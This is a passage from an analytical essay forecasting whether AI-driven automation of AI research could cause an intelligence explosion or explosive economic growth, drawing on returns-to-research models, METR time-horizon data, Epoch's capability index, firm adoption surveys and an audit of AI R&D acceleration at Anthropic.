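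A smaller project had 22 people study each other's arguments for two months, again with little convergence. It concerned the risk of a catastrophe from AI, not growth, so it supports the essay only indirectly. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of large animals on most continents after humans arrived.

Coey (2026) offers a more specific explanation in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. He thinks economists expect slower growth largely because they take "weak links" seriously, meaning tasks that hold back all production however much the others improve. This explanation is more hopeful because researchers can study particular bottlenecks and see whether AI removes them. It is also compatible with the Asterisk essay, since how many further bottlenecks someone expects depends partly on their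 starting beliefs.

### How to allow for a rare break

World economic growth has changed pace dramatically before, so a forecast should give some probability to another change. Hanson's history contains two changes of growth mode since humans began to hunt, to farming and to industry. The chance of another depends on how one counts:

- Two changes in two million years suggest a chance of 1 in 10,000 per century.
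- Two changes in the 12,000 years since the last ice age suggest about 1 in 60 per century.
- Two changes in about 26 doublings of world output suggest about 1 in 3 over the next century, if output goes on doubling every 19 years.

Counting by doublings makes sense if a new growth mode becomes possible once the economy reaches a certain size, as Hanson supposes, while counting by years makes sense if the breaks are accidents that could happen at any time. Two events are far too few to decide between these methods, and the choice changes the result by a factor of thousands.

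A century without a break does little to narrow this range. If the chance of a break is 1 in 60 per century, about 98 percent of centuries will pass without one. Even if the chance is 1 in 3, two out of three centuries will.

A forecast works best when it treats the break as a separate scenario with its own probability, instead of adding a little to the trend. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that the economy grows by 2 percent a year for the next 30 years and a 5 percent chance that it grows by 15 percent a year. In the first case it becomes 1.8 times as large, and in the second 66 times. The median outcome is 1.8 times and the average is about 5 times, but no single growth rate describes both possibilities.

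The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas took a similar approach in a paper that the journalist John Thornhill describes in *Who's right about AI*. The paper's central forecast was that AI might lift growth in American output per head to 2.1 percent a year for ten years. The bank's researchers charted extreme outcomes separately, including human extinction, in which output falls to zero.

Separate branches also make it easier to see which evidence matters. Another study of how fast households adopt appliances should hardly change the 5 percent. Evidence that AI systems can do research with little human help should change it much more, because such systems could remove one of the causes that kept past growth steady.

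## How machine researchers could change the pace

People have done nearly all the research behind past technologies, and the number of people can't be increased quickly. For most of history, better technology supported a larger population, which then had more ideas, but that link broke in rich countries when birth rates fell. AI that could do research would restore the link in a new form. Whenever such a system needed less computing power, its owner could run more copies on the same chips, and those copies would improve the technology further.

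*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems add to the research workforce as they get better and faster at AI research, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems. Older technologies have loops too. Better chips, for example, run better tools for designing chips. But further progress also gets harder, so the loop speeds progress up only if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty does.

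### A model with one parameter

Let S be the amount of research that AI software can do in a year on a fixed stock of chips, and let I be all the research that has gone into the software so far. The returns to research, r, are the number of times S doubles when I doubles. In suitable units,

S = I^r

If a fixed number of people do the research, I grows in a straight line and S takes longer and longer to double, as transistor density would if the chip industry stopped hiring. If the AI does all the research itself, research per year is proportional to S:

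dI/dt = c·S = c·I^r

where c is a constant. To double S, the AI has to multiply I by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the AI also works twice as fast as it did one doubling earlier. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r)/2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last.

If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If r is 2, each doubling takes 71 percent as long as the one before. When the first takes 12 months, the next three take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and S becomes infinite about 41 months after the start. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the one before, so when the first takes 12 months, the tenth takes almost five years.

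For r above 1, this is hyperbolic growth with ε = 1 − 1/r. The model must fail before the date when it predicts infinite growth, but it can describe a great deal of change before then. If r is 2, the first ten doublings take 40 months and make the software about a thousand times as productive.

S measures the quantity of research, not the AI's intelligence. Ord calls this kind of growth a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent. He warns that the sharp threshold at r = 1 depends on the choice of a power law, and that slightly different rules can produce a double exponential instead.

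### Estimates of the returns to research

To estimate r, researchers divide the growth rate of a technology's efficiency by the growth rate of the research put into it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates of how fast AI models have become cheaper to run or train at a fixed level of performance, and gets a factor of about 2.5 a year. Staff at the leading laboratories grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year, which makes r about 1.07.

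He compares this with other researchers' estimates for chess programs, image recognition and language models. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the model above to each central estimate.

| Software | Researchers | r | Range | Each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 15 percent longer |
| AI models, mainly the cost of running them | Tadepalli, 2026 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 4 percent shorter |
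| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 11 percent shorter |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 13 percent shorter |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 28 percent shorter |

Four of the five ranges include 1, so those four don't establish whether the loop would speed up or slow down. Even with a value above 1, the explosion can be slow. At 1.07, if the first doubling takes 12 months, it would take more than 22 years to reach infinity.

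The result also depends on what counts as research. Tadepalli counts staff, while Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also count the computing that laboratories use for experiments, and assume that total research input has tripled each year. Dividing Tadepalli's efficiency growth by that figure gives an r of about 0.84, which would make the loop slow down. Estimates of efficiency growth vary even more. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year, which imply values of r from about 0.4 to 2.1 if inputs triple each year.

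The returns to research, r, can be much higher outside software. For transistor density, r is about five, but progress in chips has not become explosive because people and factories do most of the work of improving them. High returns lead to an explosion only if the technology itself supplies the research.

### The case for an explosion

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow the first ultraintelligent machine. In the model, one follows only if r is above 1. If a machine designs a better one, but that one takes ten times as long to design the next, there is no explosion.

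The philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill this gap in 2010. His "proportionality thesis" is that greater intelligence always brings "proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems". He thought a system 10 percent more capable would probably build a successor that improved by well over 10 percent. As evidence he compared Alan Turing with an average person, arguing that a fairly small difference in ability let Turing design a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance.

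Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that Turing is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still unable to design a computer, so the example does not show that greater intelligence brings greater design ability. Both criticisms are fair. Even proportional gains could also be slow. At 10 percent per generation, a thousandfold improvement takes 73 generations, or more than 36 years at two generations a year.

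Measured values of r are better evidence than Turing. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) estimate that r is between 1 and 4 across several kinds of software, and conclude that feedback could overcome diminishing returns without more chips. However, their data come from human research and cover a far smaller range of ability than an intelligence explosion would.

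Davidson's earlier work on economic growth extends the argument to the whole economy. He suggests that AI systems could replace people in the old loop between population and ideas. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) reports that he gave a probability of more than 30 percent that human-level AI would arrive early enough to make growth of 30 percent a year possible by 2100. The probability that such growth actually happens is lower.

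In 2017, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out the conditions under which automation could make growth explosive. Both sides of the singularity debate use their results. Growth can accelerate without limit if machines can do every task involved in producing ideas and goods, but any essential tasks that still need people limit it.

### Objections to runaway growth

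Thorstad argues that claims of such extraordinary growth require extraordinary evidence. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level by month 17.9 and becomes infinite at month 18. Thorstad's demand is reasonable for a claim like that, but it has less force against the claim that AI research might go several times faster for a few years. That claim requires neither infinite growth nor machines as far above people in intelligence as people are above mice.

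Thorstad's second objection is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research led to more than forty new drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it led to less than one. He thinks the problems themselves get harder, so machines would face the same difficulty. He is probably right, but the model already allows for it. Each doubling of S takes more research than the last at any value of r, but when r is above 1 the growing workforce more than makes up for this. The objection succeeds only if r is below 1 or falls below it as the easy improvements run out.

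*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) describes a case where returns do fall that fast. Walsh, a computer scientist, expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but no runaway growth. He points out that a system could improve itself forever and still stay below a fixed level. If the first improvement takes it from 100 to 110 and each later one adds half as much as the one before, it never reaches 120. He reports that most AI systems have improved quickly at first and then only with great difficulty. Single methods often follow this pattern, but researchers have repeatedly moved to new methods, as they did in computing hardware.

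Another objection, which Walsh considers one of the strongest, is that being good at a task is different from being able to improve one's own ability to learn it. When he wrote, deep learning had transformed speech and image recognition, but people still had to make every improvement to deep learning. This argument has since weakened. Ord lists cases in which AI found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, wrote code for new AI systems and ran experiments to improve them. But these are only parts of the research process, and the remaining tasks may be the hardest to automate.

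Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. The largest chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power led only to linear gains in performance.

But whether a gain looks linear depends on the scale, as Walsh notes. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten. A straight line in rating is therefore exponential growth in the odds. The loop depends on how much more research a better system can do, which neither scale measures. Thorstad's argument therefore works best against people who treat computing power and intelligence as the same thing.

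Other limits are more distant. Walsh notes that physical laws constrain any machine, and that some problems take more computation than even exponential progress can provide. But Walsh concedes that many problems that are intractable in the worst case have good approximate solutions. Thorstad adds that the best transistors are about ten atoms wide. Growth must therefore stop somewhere, but neither writer shows that the limit is close to human ability.

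Finally, Walsh sees no reason for human intelligence to be the tipping point. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) supports him with a model in which AI self-improvement can become self-amplifying at any level of capability. This makes the danger harder to dismiss, because the change could come before AI matches people and before anyone notices an acceleration.

### Work that AI can't speed up

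Thorstad argues that one bottleneck is enough to stop an intelligence explosion. In his example, AI makes nine-tenths of the steps in improving an AI system instantaneous but leaves the rest as slow as before. The whole process then goes ten times as fast, and more progress on the automated steps can't speed it up any further.

In Tadepalli's account, an explosion requires AI to improve fast enough in both capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of research it does on those tasks per unit of computing. Large numbers can't always replace ability. Tadepalli doubts, for example, that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that need people hold back the rest. Improving capability alone means the same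 chips have to cover more and more tasks.

The maximum speed of research depends on how far fast progress on some tasks can make up for slow progress on others. If AI can do 90 percent of tasks and has unlimited computing, research can go at most ten times as fast when no such substitution is possible, as in Thorstad's example. Under Tadepalli's preferred assumption about substitution, it can go up to about 370 times as fast. He takes that assumption from an economic model of automation, and the range he considers plausible includes no substitution.

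He measures an AI model's capability by its time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. From the lengths of 96 tasks in a test suite by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. This gives returns to research for capability of 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate assumes that a task's length determines how hard it is for AI. But choosing which question to study may take an expert five minutes and still be one of the last things that AI learns to do well.

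Tadepalli then drew random values from each input's plausible range 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from the past. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the draws. Knowing its true rate of progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24 percent.

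His calculation covers only the computing that runs AI researchers, but laboratories also need computing to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and experiments took the rest. If every new idea needs a large experiment, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Better researchers might choose experiments more carefully, but an attempt to measure how far labour can replace experiments was inconclusive.

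Eth and Davidson accept that training a system from scratch takes months, though they think there are ways around this delay. In the example with r at 2, the fifth doubling takes three months and the sixth about two. If every doubling needed a new three-month training run, the doublings would stop getting shorter after the fifth. The software would still improve 16-fold a year, but the improvement would never become infinite.

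A fixed stock of chips may also limit the gains from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past algorithmic improvements helped large training runs more than small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm is useless until someone has enough computing power to exploit it, so the loop stalls without new chips. But they add that researchers may have found this kind of improvement because they expected to have more computing power each year. With a fixed supply, researchers might look for a different kind.

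Making more chips requires physical work. Thorstad lists mining, building factories, making equipment and supplying electricity, and doubts that anyone could make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. Getting permission to build can also be a bottleneck. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues take from The Economist. An explosion in software alone would avoid most of these delays, but all its gains would have to be made on existing chips.

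### Signs in the wider economy

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked in economic statistics for evidence of a singularity, which he defines as a boundary beyond which rapid progress in computing and AI makes economic growth accelerate sharply. Whether the economy can reach it depends mainly on how easily information can replace other inputs, such as labour and ordinary machinery. If it replaces them easily, computing takes over more of production as it gets cheaper, and growth speeds up. If not, the scarce inputs limit growth, just as the tasks that need people limit the pace of AI research.

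*Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises Nordhaus's six tests. Productivity growth should rise as a singularity approaches, but it was slowing. Capital owners' share of income should approach 100 percent as machines replace workers. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, which the post takes to mean not before 2100.

Nordhaus revised the paper in 2017 and published it in a journal in 2021, so even the final version came out before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. World output has since grown by about 3 percent a year, which gives no sign of an explosion either. But these tests would probably detect an explosion late, because earlier technologies took a long time to raise productivity.

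The economist Quiggin (2026) asks a similar question about demand in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, a November 2026 repost of his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book with a new introduction. He argues that the outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which is the percentage increase in the amount people buy when the price falls by 1 percent. As computation gets cheaper, total spending on it rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

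Small differences in elasticity matter because the price of computation falls so far. If computation becomes a thousand times cheaper, spending on it quadruples with an elasticity of 1.2 but falls to a quarter with an elasticity of 0.8. Quiggin says the elasticity has been so close to 1 for decades that information technology has kept a roughly constant share of the economy.

If superintelligent agents are built, he expects AI to grow fast enough to take over the economy. Otherwise, it may transform fields such as coding and mathematics but leave many others largely unchanged, and investors would then lose most of the money they have put into data centres. He finds the second outcome "a bit more plausible" for now, but says no one can tell for sure. His 2005 review gives an example of uneven progress. Kurzweil's book took six weeks to reach him by post from the United States, about as long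 as a steamship would have taken in his great-grandfather's time, while anyone online could download shelves of books in minutes.

For decades people bought computation to help workers, so the past elasticity may be a poor guide to demand for computation that replaces them. Low demand would not necessarily stop a software explosion, which needs no new chips. It would mainly weaken a slower loop, in which AI companies use their revenue to buy more chips and data to build better AI.

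### How strong the loop is now

In AI research, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop can already sustain an acceleration with no growth in staff or computing. They draw the research process as a set of arrows, each standing for an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. Multiplying the elasticities around the loop gives its strength. Progress accelerates if this product, adjusted for the growing difficulty of research, is above 1.

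The calculation combines three quantities:

- The returns to research. Both the efficiency of algorithms and the research put into them have roughly tripled each year, so they set this at 1.
- The effect of better algorithms on capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. A model gains one point for about every 15 percent increase in efficiency.
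- The effect of capability on research productivity. Nobody has measured this well.

With returns of 1, a 15 percent increase in efficiency takes about 15 percent more research. So the loop sustains itself if an AI model that scores one point higher makes researchers at least 15 percent more productive.

One rough estimate of the actual gain compares two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early in 2025 there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that it made them about four times as productive. Even if all of that gain came from the 16 points, it works out to about 9 percent per point, well below the threshold of 15 percent, which would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

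The fourfold figure is probably too high, since people may overestimate how much a tool helps them. It also covers only the work of staff, and laboratories need computing for research too. Both points suggest that the true gain was below 9 percent.

But 9 percent is an average over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the gain rose steadily from zero over the 16 points, an average of 9 percent would mean about 18 percent at the end, which is above the threshold. If AI only doubled productivity, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the gain at the end would have been about 9 percent. Their average is therefore decent evidence that the loop did not sustain itself over the whole period, but weaker evidence about how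 strong it is now.

An experiment by METR suggests that AI agents can't yet keep improving AI systems as people can. METR asked agents to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. People could keep finding improvements at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed. The result for the agents comes from a single run on one task.

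A stronger loop might also produce only a brief spurt. Suppose training has two steps that each take half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the computing for that step, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI progress could speed up in work that computers can easily check, such as coding and mathematics, without speeding up as much in the skills that most of the economy needs.

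Tadepalli's result is compatible with theirs because he asks a different question. They estimate the loop's strength today, when people still do much of the work, while he estimates whether it would eventually become explosive if automation kept spreading at its recent pace. Two of them call the paper's calibration "very loose" in a METR research note (2026) and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

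A laboratory could reduce the uncertainty with a randomised trial. It could give Claude Opus 4.7 to a random half of its research teams and Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher, to the other half. On this calculation, the loop would sustain itself if the teams with Opus 4.8 made at least 15 percent more progress.

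## AI progress and uptake compared with earlier technologies

If AI is already speeding up AI research, AI systems should be improving at a rising rate. METR and the research group Epoch AI have measured AI capability for long enough for a first test of this. Surveys and company figures also make it possible to compare the spread of AI with the spread of earlier technologies such as the PC and electricity.

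### The length of task that AI can complete

To estimate time horizons, METR pays programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do most of the tasks in its test, then runs each AI model on every task six times. It fits a logistic curve to the results to estimate the model's chance of success at any task length. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the model has a 50 percent chance of success. It measures how hard the work is, not how long the model takes. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do.

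In January, METR (2026) enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated how long the horizon takes to double.

| Models from | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

All three rows include the newest models, so their periods overlap. They show that the horizon has grown faster since 2024 than before, but not that growth is still speeding up. The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. With the new tasks, METR's estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, and these changes alone made the trend steeper.

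Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) put it at 4.2 months for METR's 80 percent horizon. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave roughly four months.

Comparisons between single models are too noisy to show whether the doubling time is still falling. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's corrected figures, in which the horizon at a 50 percent success rate rose from about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That would imply a doubling time of about two months, but the margin of error for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizon rose from 49 to 70 minutes between the same two models, which implies a doubling time of nearly five months. Anthropic's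 next large model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached about four hours at 80 percent, according to Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

METR warns that any time-horizon estimate above 16 hours is unreliable. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. The best models now fail so few tasks that the point where their success curve crosses 50 percent depends on a few long tasks whose human times nobody has measured.

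METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, for models up to March 2025, an exponential fitted the trend in time horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR saw no levelling off that would justify a logistic curve. The comparison is now out of date because it excludes most of the models that revealed the faster pace.

### One change of pace or a shrinking doubling time

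Epoch's Capabilities Index also shows a speed-up. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reports that the best score rose around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before, which implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year. A later Epoch analysis gives 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year.

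A point on this scale has no natural meaning. Epoch set the scale by scoring Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon. At that rate, 8 points a year means a doubling every seven and a half months, and 15 points a year means one every four months. Both are close to METR's results for the same periods, so METR and Epoch have probably detected the same speed-up. But the rule of thumb comes from models that both had tested, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

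A steady gain of 15 points a year is linear on Epoch's scale and exponential in METR's hours, and both descriptions are equally correct. A sudden change of slope appears in both units, but a gradual bend can appear or disappear when the unit changes, so whether AI progress is exponential depends partly on how people choose to measure it.

A single change of slope also differs from a doubling time that keeps shrinking. If the doubling time fell once, from seven months to four, and then stayed there, the horizon would grow exponentially and never become infinite. On a hyperbola, the doubling time falls linearly to zero. For example, if it fell this way from seven months in mid-2021 to four months at the start of 2025, it would reach about two and a half months by autumn 2026 and zero in the second half of 2029.

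These two patterns predict different gains between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. If five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling, the index should have risen by about 21 points on the hyperbola and about 16 with a constant doubling time of four months. It rose by 17, which favours a single change of pace. However, the hyperbola's prediction was only about four points too high, which is less than one doubling, and different starting assumptions would change it by as much.

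### A forecast that the fastest years are over

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, expected AI to slow down instead. They modelled its history as a sum of logistic curves, one for each wave of interest in the field:

N(t) = a0 + Σ a_i/(1 + exp(−(t − m_i)/w_i))

N is the total number of notable AI systems built to date. Each wave i has a ceiling a_i, a midpoint m_i, when it grows fastest, and a width w_i. Fitted to data from 1950 to 2023, the model has three waves, with midpoints in 1957, 1993 and 2024. The first two have ceilings of 15 and 63 systems, and the third, the deep-learning wave, has a ceiling of 1,665. The third wave takes about 19 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling, similar to the 17 years that Greene and colleagues found for digital technologies.

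Jin and colleagues conclude that the current wave will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless someone makes a fundamental breakthrough, and that a singularity is therefore unlikely in the foreseeable future. They found almost the same midpoint, late 2024, using counts of AI research papers.

The data stop in 2023, before the midpoint the model estimates from them, so the ceiling of 1,665 is mostly extrapolation. Jin and colleagues also tested a log-periodic power law, an equation some economists use for financial bubbles, in which growth speeds up towards a critical date. It explained 99.95 percent of the variation in the total number of systems, compared with 99.96 percent for the sum of logistic curves. The data therefore fit a coming slowdown and an approaching critical date almost equally well.

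Progress as measured by both METR and Epoch sped up at about the time the third wave was supposed to peak, and neither measure shows a slowdown since. This does not refute the forecast, because on the fitted curve the number of systems should still be growing at more than 90 percent of its top speed at the end of 2026 and should not fall to half that speed until about 2032. The bigger problem is that the forecast is about the number of notable systems people build, not what those systems can do. If three companies built all the best models, the count could fall while capability rose faster than ever. Because the forecast assumes no fundamental breakthrough, it also can't be evidence that none will happen.

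### What AI contributes to AI research

More direct evidence comes from inside the laboratories, although they produce most of it themselves.

| Measure | Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1 percent in February 2026, 26 percent in August | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
| Productivity of Anthropic staff with its best internal model | About 12 times that without AI | Informal polls of the staff |
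| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier pace | METR, from Anthropic's data |
| Length of real research tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time | About 9 minutes at Google, 16 at OpenAI | The companies, with an adjustment by Naam for OpenAI |

Humans still supervise the work that Claude leads. When Anthropic published the 26 percent figure in September, it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Estimates of the speed-up then rose quickly. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* lists a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, 1.7 times in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, and 1.9 times in METR's study in November.

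That study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the closest thing to an outside audit. METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's data on computing, staffing and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR concluded that the company had made about two years of progress in one. The 95 percent interval for the 1.9-fold speed-up is 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's overall estimate, which allows for more kinds of error, is 1.3 to 3.

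METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the speed-up. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. By simple proportion, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its former level.

If Anthropic used to improve at the industry's 15 points a year, and if its internal index has the same scale as Epoch's, its pace is now about 28 points. That corresponds to a horizon that doubles roughly every two months, faster even than the illustrative hyperbola requires for late 2026. But there are several reasons to doubt that AI progress as a whole has changed so much:

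- The result depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories.
- Anthropic started behind. Naam argues that much of its acceleration came from catching up with the leaders, which can happen only once.
- Other inputs grew too. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the speed-up. METR's finding about training compute does not exclude this, because a laboratory can also spend on staff, data and experiments.
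- The comparison period may be unusual. METR itself warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been abnormally slow, and that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check.

Much of the evidence that progress has sped up comes from unreleased models. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump with Mythos Preview and no change in the rate of progress afterwards. Outsiders can't examine the evidence on the unreleased models, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying that the details could help other developers go faster.

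A twelvefold gain for individuals can be consistent with a twofold gain for the company. If AI made 55 percent of the work twelve times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. METR did not rely on the polls, which it considered very weak evidence because people answered with little effort. It also found that AI mostly assists researchers and makes few contributions entirely on its own, though it expects more of these soon.

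METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in this conclusion. In a separate document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, and thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

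A one-time doubling of pace would be a second change of slope, like the one in 2024. In the self-sustaining loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the pace would keep rising even without growth in staff or computing. A year of data from a company that was expanding both can't show whether that would happen.

### Short tasks and tasks without clear answers

Naam thinks all forecasts based on METR's test are badly wrong about real work. OpenAI and Google have published how often AI succeeds at the research tasks their own staff give it. The horizons forecasters derive from Epoch's index are 33 times too long by OpenAI's figures and 41 times too long by Google's.

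Part of the 33-fold gap arises because METR's human times come from people who are new to a project. Naam notes that an expert in the field could be as much as ten times faster, which could account for most of the gap and leave a factor of about three. Even the whole gap is only five doublings, so if real-world horizons also doubled every four months, they would be about 20 months behind the test.

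Naam's claim about growth is therefore more important. In September he concluded that OpenAI's first series, from January to July 2026, was flat. Using the data OpenAI added in November, he finds that the real-task horizon grew between June and October, but far more slowly than the forecasts implied. If this continues, the delay will keep getting longer.

The figures may understate progress, however, because researchers choose what to delegate. As models improve, staff are likely to give them harder problems, so the success rate for 15-minute tasks could stay level even if the models had become much better. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but those tasks are cleaner than the problems researchers usually face. To separate model improvement from the change in task difficulty, OpenAI would have to run its older models on the tasks its staff delegate today.

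METR has added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests of AI models (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Progress remained exponential on tasks with checkable answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

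Developers train models largely by rewarding correct answers. This works well for code and mathematics but is harder to do when success takes months to recognise. If judgement improves much more slowly than coding, it could become the bottleneck in AI research.

### How fast people have taken up AI

By number of users, ChatGPT has spread faster than any of the household products in the earlier comparisons. OpenAI launched it at the end of November 2022 and reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023. In October 2025, less than three years after the launch, the company reported 800 million, about a tenth of the world's population. By Neumann's figures, the PC took nine years to go from 10 to 25 percent of American homes.

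Like YouTube, however, ChatGPT was a free website for people who already owned a phone or computer. Weekly use is also a low threshold, since one question a week counts.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss a survey in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20 percent who had used PCs after three years. They object that the comparison ignores how much a PC cost and how many hours people spend with each technology. In the same survey, AI assisted with between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of all working hours.

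Firms have moved at a more familiar pace. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, the share of firms that use AI rose from about 18 percent in November 2025 to 22 percent in July 2026, on an unchanged question. On a logistic curve with all firms as the ceiling, the odds of use grew from 0.22 to 0.28 in eight months, which gives

b = ln(0.282/0.220)/0.67, or about 0.38 per year

At that slope, AI would take nearly 12 years to spread from 10 to 90 percent of firms, reaching 90 percent around 2035. Rounding in the 18 and 22 percent figures alone means the duration could be anywhere from 9 to 16 years. That whole range is well below the 27.5 years for the median technology in Greene and colleagues' data, and close to the 12 years a typical consumer product takes in the Bass model. So far, AI is spreading through American firms quickly, but not at an unprecedented speed.

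Wider use of AI also does not necessarily bring higher profits. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on profits before interest and tax stayed at 37 percent. These figures rely on managers' own answers, and the profit figure would miss any gains that companies passed on to customers through lower prices.

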